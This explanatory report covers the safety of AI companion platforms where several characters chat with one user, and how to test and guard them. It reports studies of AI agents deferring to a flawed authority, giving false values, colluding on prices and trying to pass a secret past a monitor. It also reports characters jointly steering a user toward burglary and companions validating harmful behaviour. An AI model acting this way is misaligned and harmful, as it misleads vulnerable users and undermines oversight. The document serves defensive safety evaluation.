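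Several characters together might encourage a user's harmful plan more than one character would alone. Suppose Dana, a user, says she will stop paying rent to punish her landlord. One character, Ines, cheers her on, which makes another, Tobias, more likely to agree. Dana then sees two friends with different temperaments on her side. People in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment followed unanimous advisers much more often than divided ones, and Sasaki and Inaba's work suggests that a character Dana has befriended may influence her more than a stranger would.

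The most worrying possibility is that a second character repeats a user's false belief back to them. Dana tells Tobias in private that her neighbour might be reporting on her to the landlord. If the characters share a memory store, Mara could mention "your neighbour's reports" a week later, without the "might". Dana may take this as confirmation, although the only evidence is her own suspicion. This could worsen a delusion more than a chat with only one character would, because there she would at least know that the character had heard the idea from her. A developer could reduce the risk by storing who made each claim and how sure they were, and by keeping private remarks out of the shared store.

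A cast could also protect a user. If one character pointed out that Dana could be evicted, and didn't yield to the others, the cast would no longer be unanimous.

Friends in the chat would be a better safeguard, since they know Dana's life outside it and don't depend on the same model. This is the most plausible part of Shapes' claim, but it supports adding people, not characters. The friends might do as much good in an ordinary group chat, and they may be asleep at three in the morning, when every character can still reply. Public chats may also contain only strangers. To test the claim, Shapes would need to compare people who chat with a single character alone, people who chat with characters and friends, and people who chat with several characters but no friends.

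Teenagers deserve particular care on these platforms. The robots in Vollmer and colleagues' experiment swayed young children but not adults, and nobody has shown how susceptible teenagers are.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California and New York both regulate companion chatbots, but they define them differently. As Rijo explains, California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that remember earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Both exclude customer service bots.

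The California law requires a notice that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators also need a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it has to remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. New York requires a similar procedure for suicide and self-harm, and reminders every three hours for users of any age.

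Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or techniques that work below a person's awareness, if they distort someone's decisions and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban also covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Eom and colleagues argue that the Act as a whole suits task-based AI better than companions, whose harms build up over weeks or months. A character scripted to be persuaded by a sales pitch might count as deceptive, but getting a user to buy an expensive subscription may not count as significant harm.

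China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft, which may differ from the final rules, required providers to tell users they were talking to an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors.

The two state definitions and the EU ban have no special provision for several characters. This could matter in New York if Tobias remembers what Dana said, Ines asks Dana how she feels, and Mara keeps up the personal conversation. No single character would meet all three conditions, but the platform as a whole would. Because the law refers to a system, a court would probably consider the characters together.

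The notice "you are talking to an AI" is enough in a private chat, but in a chat with four people and three characters, the user needs to know which members are AI. A reminder every three hours does not identify them. A permanent label beside each character's name would, but Shapes presents the absence of such labels as one of its attractions.

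## Testing a group of characters for safety

Wei and colleagues tested the characters on 16 platforms one at a time, so their test can't show how characters respond to one another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 safety tests and argue that testing agents singly cannot predict the risks of combining them. Tests of single agents also give inconsistent results. When the researchers ran twelve models on four tests, the agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. A character that passes one test may therefore fail another, even when both test it alone.

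### When safe agents fail together

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often groups of agents failed in 15 test settings where they traded, planned or passed work along a chain. The agents had tasks to complete and were not characters in a chat. The table shows results from seven of the settings.

| Setting | Failure | How often |
|---|---|---|
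| Ambiguous travel and trading requests | The agents went ahead without asking what the user meant | 12 of 12 runs |
| Treatment plan, with a mistaken senior doctor described as experienced | The final plan repeated the doctor's mistake | 10 of 10 runs |
| The same plan without that description | The final plan repeated the doctor's mistake | 0 of 10 runs |
| One drone tells another the value of each target | The first drone gave some false values | 8 of 8 runs |
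| Investing under a user's mistaken instruction | The agents did not change course early | 11 of 12 runs |
| A false news story from popular sources | The final verdict was that the story was true | 6 of 10 runs |
| Three sellers setting prices | Prices kept rising or stayed high | 4 of 15 runs |
| Sending a secret number past a monitor | The number got through | 0 of 10 runs |

The first row is weaker evidence for testing groups than it appears. GPT-4o responded to the ambiguous requests with clarifying questions when it received them directly, but never did so in a chain of agents. In one case, a planner chose a "Springfield" without checking which one the user wanted. The planner came first in the chain and had received no messages from other agents, so their messages cannot explain its failure. Its role probably does, because it was prompted to turn requests into itineraries. Huang and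 colleagues did not test the planner alone with its role, which would have settled the matter. A developer who wants to measure what a group adds should test each character alone with its full persona, since the bare model may behave differently.

The treatment-plan experiment is stronger evidence. One agent wrote a plan that followed medical guidelines, and a "senior doctor" agent then proposed a worse one. Two more agents checked the plan for problems such as allergies and wrote the final version. The doctor made the same mistake in both conditions, which differed only in the last two agents' prompts. In one condition, the prompts described the doctor as highly experienced and warned that authorities can be wrong. In that condition, the two agents followed the doctor every time. With a competent doctor, both would probably have seemed reliable. A cast can have the same weakness if Tobias's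 persona describes him as looking up to Ines.

That warning was one of several safeguards that failed. Another was the checking agent, which approved the doctor's plan. In a setting where five agents shared a server, an instruction to put the server's limit first reduced overloading but didn't end it. A change at group level worked better when three agents with conflicting customs had to plan a festival. Only one of three runs reached the score that counted as agreement, but all three runs did when the agent that summarised each round also proposed compromises.

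Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent these risks on their own. They tested prompt instructions and checking roles but not filters or separately trained guards, so the conclusion goes further than their evidence. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites related work on price-fixing in which rules enforced by the system reduced collusion where prompts alone could fail.

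Most conditions had three to ten runs. Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 37%, and no failures in ten runs are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. The experiments are therefore better evidence that groups can fail in these ways than of how often they would fail.

### Choosing which groups to test

A platform with 100 characters has 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 groups of three and 3,921,225 groups of four. Testing every group of four once with each combination of ten topics, five simulated users and three conversation lengths would take 588,183,750 conversations.

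Testing a random sample of groups is a reasonable start. If 1% of groups would fail a test, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This holds however many groups there are, so if all 300 pass, that is good evidence that fewer than about 1% would fail. But 1% of the groups of four is about 39,000 groups, and users may choose some of them often. A platform that knows which groups its users build should sample those more heavily.

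The developer can also make sure that every pair of characters meets. Each group of four contains six pairs, so covering all 4,950 pairs among 100 characters takes at least 825 groups, and 825 is enough if the groups are arranged so that each pair meets exactly once. But these groups cover only 2% of the possible groups of three, so they would usually miss a problem that needs three particular characters.

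The sample should include some groups chosen for what is already known about their members. These could be groups with the cruel and hostile characters that did poorly in Wei and colleagues' tests, jealous characters, or characters whose personas defer to another member. The developer could test pairs first and then add members to the pairs that did worst. This saves effort, but a pair has no majority, and a larger group can have a tipping point that tests of pairs would miss.

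### Measuring the group effect

The group effect is the difference between how characters behave together and what their behaviour alone would predict. Suppose three characters each produce an unsafe reply in 2% of rounds when tested alone. If their failures are independent, the share of rounds with at least one unsafe reply should be:

1 − (1 − 0.02)³ = 0.059

If the group produces one in 15% of rounds, the effect is about 9 percentage points.

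A result of 15% means that at least one character fails more often in the group than alone, even if characters on the same model make similar errors and so don't fail independently. If each of the three still failed in 2% of rounds, the share of rounds with at least one failure would be between 2%, if they always failed together, and 6%, if they never did. All three might have risen to about 5.3%, or one might have risen to 11.5% while the others stayed at 2%. To find out, the developer has to count each character's failures separately.

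The measurement also needs many conversations. If a character gives four unsafe replies in 200 rounds, its measured rate is 2%, but its true rate could be as high as 5%. Three characters with a 5% rate would produce at least one unsafe reply in 14% of rounds, even without any group effect. With 2,000 rounds per character and the same 2% result, the highest plausible figure for the three together drops from 14% to about 8%. Rounds from the same conversation resemble one another, so the uncertainty is larger than this unless each round comes from a separate conversation.

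One character can also reduce another's unsafe behavior. If Tobias objects whenever Ines suggests something reckless, she may make such suggestions less often. A developer who only looks for failures would miss this, and might later remove the character who was keeping the group safe.

### Alone, with neutral partners and with a harmful partner

A higher failure rate does not show whether the characters influenced one another or the transcript was simply longer. Suppose a user, Dana, wants a flat she can't afford, and the test counts any reply that helps her fake a payslip as a failure. The developer runs the character Ines through the same conversation under three conditions.

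| Condition | Other speakers | Ines's unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 2% |
| Neutral partners | Two characters who discuss flats and never mention the payslip | 3% |
| Harmful partner | One neutral character, and Mara, who tells Dana that everyone fakes payslips | 12% |

The mere presence of another character accounts for one point, and Mara's messages account for the other nine. For a fair comparison, the partners' lines should be scripted, and Mara's should be about as long as those of the neutral character she replaces. Dana's messages should also stay the same. The test should count only Ines's replies, since Mara is told to cause trouble.

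The developer can then look for the cause. Pierucci and colleagues recommend changing one feature of the interaction at a time, such as who can see which messages, who speaks first, or how much the agents remember. If Ines's rate falls to 3% when the program hides Mara's messages from her, those messages are the likely cause. Putting the same words into the transcript without Mara's name would show whether it matters who wrote them. Removing Mara halfway through would show whether her influence lasts. The developer can also use any change that works as a fix, because the program controls these features.

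Scripted partners can't respond to Ines, so the developer still has to let the real characters talk freely. Two characters may gradually encourage each other in a way the developer didn't anticipate when writing the scripts.

### Characters, users, length and judges

Two studies show how researchers build such tests for a single companion. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 1,300 settings covering 13 kinds of harm, from hate speech to manipulation. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika, a companion app with about 542,000 monthly users. The researchers ran their conversations through the app itself, so their results reflect any filters and memory that Replika adds to its model.

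| Part of the test | *CompanionSafe* | Replika study | What a cast would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | A short description written to suit each user | Replika in boyfriend or girlfriend mode | Relationships between the characters, and what each one knows |
| Simulated user | 1,300 personas | Nine personas from five high-risk groups | Choices about whom to address, when to stay silent and whose side to take |
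| Length | 1, 3, 5 or 7 turns | Up to 15 turns per scenario, after 40 introductory exchanges | Counts of each character's replies as well as the user's turns |
| Judge | A model that labels the whole conversation | A model that labels each exchange | A label for each character and one for the whole scene |

The simulated user has a large effect on the results. In *CompanionSafe*, a model plays the user, is told which harm is being tested, and keeps trying to elicit it. Liao and colleagues tried four models in this role on a sample of the settings. The share of unsafe conversations was 5.1% with GPT-4o mini as the user and 18.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They chose Gemini because it exposed the most failures. That makes sense for a stress test, but it means the rates are not estimates of how often ordinary users would have unsafe conversations.

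Replika gave harmful replies in 15.2% of 1,674 exchanges. The rate was 62.5% when users with an eating disorder talked about making up for what they had eaten, and 56.2% when traumatised users talked about drugs or alcohol. Replika often mirrored what the user said or treated it as normal.

In *CompanionSafe*, the average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one turn to 28.1% with seven. This doesn't mean that each reply became riskier, because about 44% of the seven-turn conversations would have been unsafe if every turn had carried the same independent risk as a one-turn conversation. Three characters can produce 21 replies in seven turns, so part of any increase would come from the extra chances to fail.

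The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, and its labels agreed closely with those of human raters in a check of 390 conversations. It may be less reliable at identifying when a conversation became unsafe. It labeled about 4.6% of the seven-turn conversations unsafe at the first turn, less than half the rate in the one-turn conversations. The first turns should have been equally risky, so the judge may have quoted the clearest failure in a long conversation and missed an earlier one. With a group of characters, the judge could make the same kind of error by attributing a failure to the character who joined in instead of the one who started it.

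*CompanionSafe* instructs its judge that messages from third parties "provide context but are never themselves violations". This works well for the test with a harmful partner, where the judge should assess Ines and not Mara. For a real cast, the judge would have to treat each character in turn as the one under test. Otherwise it would not mark anything the other characters said, however harmful.

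Some categories would also need to change. *CompanionSafe* counts a character as unfaithful if it expresses romantic feelings for anyone other than the user during an established relationship. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest overall failure rate of the ten models, 3.8%, but failed in 27% of conversations about infidelity. In a group story, Ines might flirt with Tobias because the plot requires it. Whether this is a failure depends on what the user has agreed to, which the judge would have to know.

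### When no single line is unsafe

Suppose Dana is angry with her landlord. Mara says that Dana deserves to know what he has written about her. Tobias mentions that landlords usually keep their records in an office. Ines adds that this landlord's office is empty after six. None of these remarks is alarming on its own, but together they suggest a burglary.

The *CompanionSafe* judge could easily miss this. It can label a conversation unsafe only if it quotes at least one passage from the character under test, and none of these lines would be convincing evidence. If it did flag a line, it would probably be Ines's, because the suggestion becomes clear only when she speaks. If the characters spoke in a different order, it would flag someone else's. A fairer method is to remove each line in turn and check whether the rest still suggests a burglary. If removing any one of the three makes the scene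 harmless, the combination is the problem, and retraining one character won't solve it.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report written for the Australian government, ask who can act when agents fail together. They distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and open environments that nobody governs. The report focuses on agents dealing with other agents rather than with people, but most companion platforms clearly belong in the first group. Different users may have written Ines, Tobias and Mara, and none of those users could know that the three would meet. But the platform runs all three characters, picks the next speaker and can read the whole transcript.

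The platform is therefore the only party that can prevent such a scene, even if someone else would also be legally liable. It was less clear who had control when Shapes ran its characters on Discord, because each company controlled only part of the system.

### Where test results can mislead

Neither *CompanionSafe* nor the Replika study compared its simulated users with real people in the same conversations. Juneja and Lomidze did take some care over theirs. A clinical psychologist chose the descriptions, and a second program checked every message against the persona, asking for up to two rewrites. The simulated users also filled in standard questionnaires, and all scored in the severe or clinical range. But a model that has just read a description of a severely depressed person can be expected to answer as a depressed person would, so the scores show that it followed its description but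 are little evidence of how such a person would reply to Replika.

The problem is greater with a group, because a simulated user doesn't feel left out. It is also a language model, so it may give in to a claim because several characters have repeated it. Tests with simulated users can show what the characters say, but researchers need experiments with people to learn whether Dana would believe them or feel she had to agree.

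Results also depend on how a developer gives a character its personality. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 personalities to four models, either by describing them in the prompt or by steering the model's internal activity, as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to an average of 17% of harmful requests when a prompt set the personality and 62% when steering did. For Gemma 3 27B, the averages were 32% with prompting and 11% with steering.

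The ranking of personalities could also change with the method. On Llama, a highly conscientious and agreeable character was among the safest when described in a prompt, with 3.8% unsafe answers in one comparison. Steering the model towards the same traits raised the figure to 81.8%, probably because the model's internal direction for conscientiousness points away from its direction for refusing requests. Adding five harmless sample dialogues to the prompt lowered Llama's average rate of unsafe answers from 17% to 6%. A developer should therefore test characters exactly as the product will run them, and test them again after changing the method, because a cast that was safe with prompts may behave differently once the company trains the personalities into its model.

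Adding more judges may not help if they can see one another's verdicts. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) found that models tend to adopt the verdicts they are shown, so if those verdicts are wrong, a majority vote repeats the mistake.

### Guards that read the whole scene

A guard is a separate model that checks conversations while people are using the product. One that reads each message in isolation would miss the burglary scene, so a group needs a guard that reads the conversation so far. Liao and colleagues built such a guard, CompanionGuard, for single companions. They took the conversations that had failed their test and cut each one at the first unsafe reply. The conversation up to and including that reply became an unsafe example, and the part before it became a safe one. They used 16,846 examples to train Llama Guard 3 8B, a small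 general-purpose guard, and tested it on another 857.

The category score in the table covers the 13 kinds of harm and "safe". It runs from 0 to 100, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it. All five systems had instructions that described the 13 kinds of harm.

| Guard | Correct on safe or unsafe | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 73.5% | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0% | 57.2 |
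| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 55.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 59.6% | 37.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, before training | 46.7% | 20.2 |

CompanionGuard is a clear improvement on existing guards, and it does about as well as much larger models at telling safe from unsafe. But 62% of the test examples were unsafe, so a guard that labelled every example "unsafe" would have been right 62% of the time. CompanionGuard's score also varied widely by harm: 78 for controlling behaviour, 46 for manipulation and 24 for disregard of the user's feelings. Manipulation is one of the easiest harms for several characters to carry out together.

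False alarms are a more practical problem. CompanionGuard flagged 27% of the safe examples and caught about 74% of the unsafe ones, a figure calculated from its other results. At those rates, if 20 of every 1,000 replies on a platform were unsafe, the guard would catch about 15 of them and also flag about 265 harmless replies. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because the safe examples all came from conversations that were about to go wrong. Even so, blocking every flagged reply would ruin many stories.

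CompanionGuard's score for detecting unsafe conversations fell from 77 in the original test to 42 and 59 on two sets of real conversations. Flagging every conversation in those sets would have scored higher, at 46 and 88. CompanionGuard still beat the guard that Liao and colleagues had started from. Human annotators may have applied different standards from the *CompanionSafe* judge, but the drop also suggests that simulated conversations are only a rough substitute for real ones.

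All of these results come from conversations between one user and one companion. CompanionGuard's instructions mention third parties, again only as context, and its transcripts label only a user and an assistant. A guard for several characters would need each speaker's name and training examples in which harm builds up across characters. A developer could take these examples from failed group tests. Cutting the transcripts at the right place is worth the effort, because a version of CompanionGuard trained on whole conversations flagged 46% of safe examples, compared with 27% for the version trained on cut transcripts. When no single line is unsafe, the cut should come after the line that makes the scene harmful as a whole.

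The program also has to handle a blocked reply differently in a group. Hiding it from the user is enough when only one character could repeat it. If the reply stays in the shared transcript, Tobias and Mara will read it before they answer, and Dana may see its effects without seeing the reply itself.
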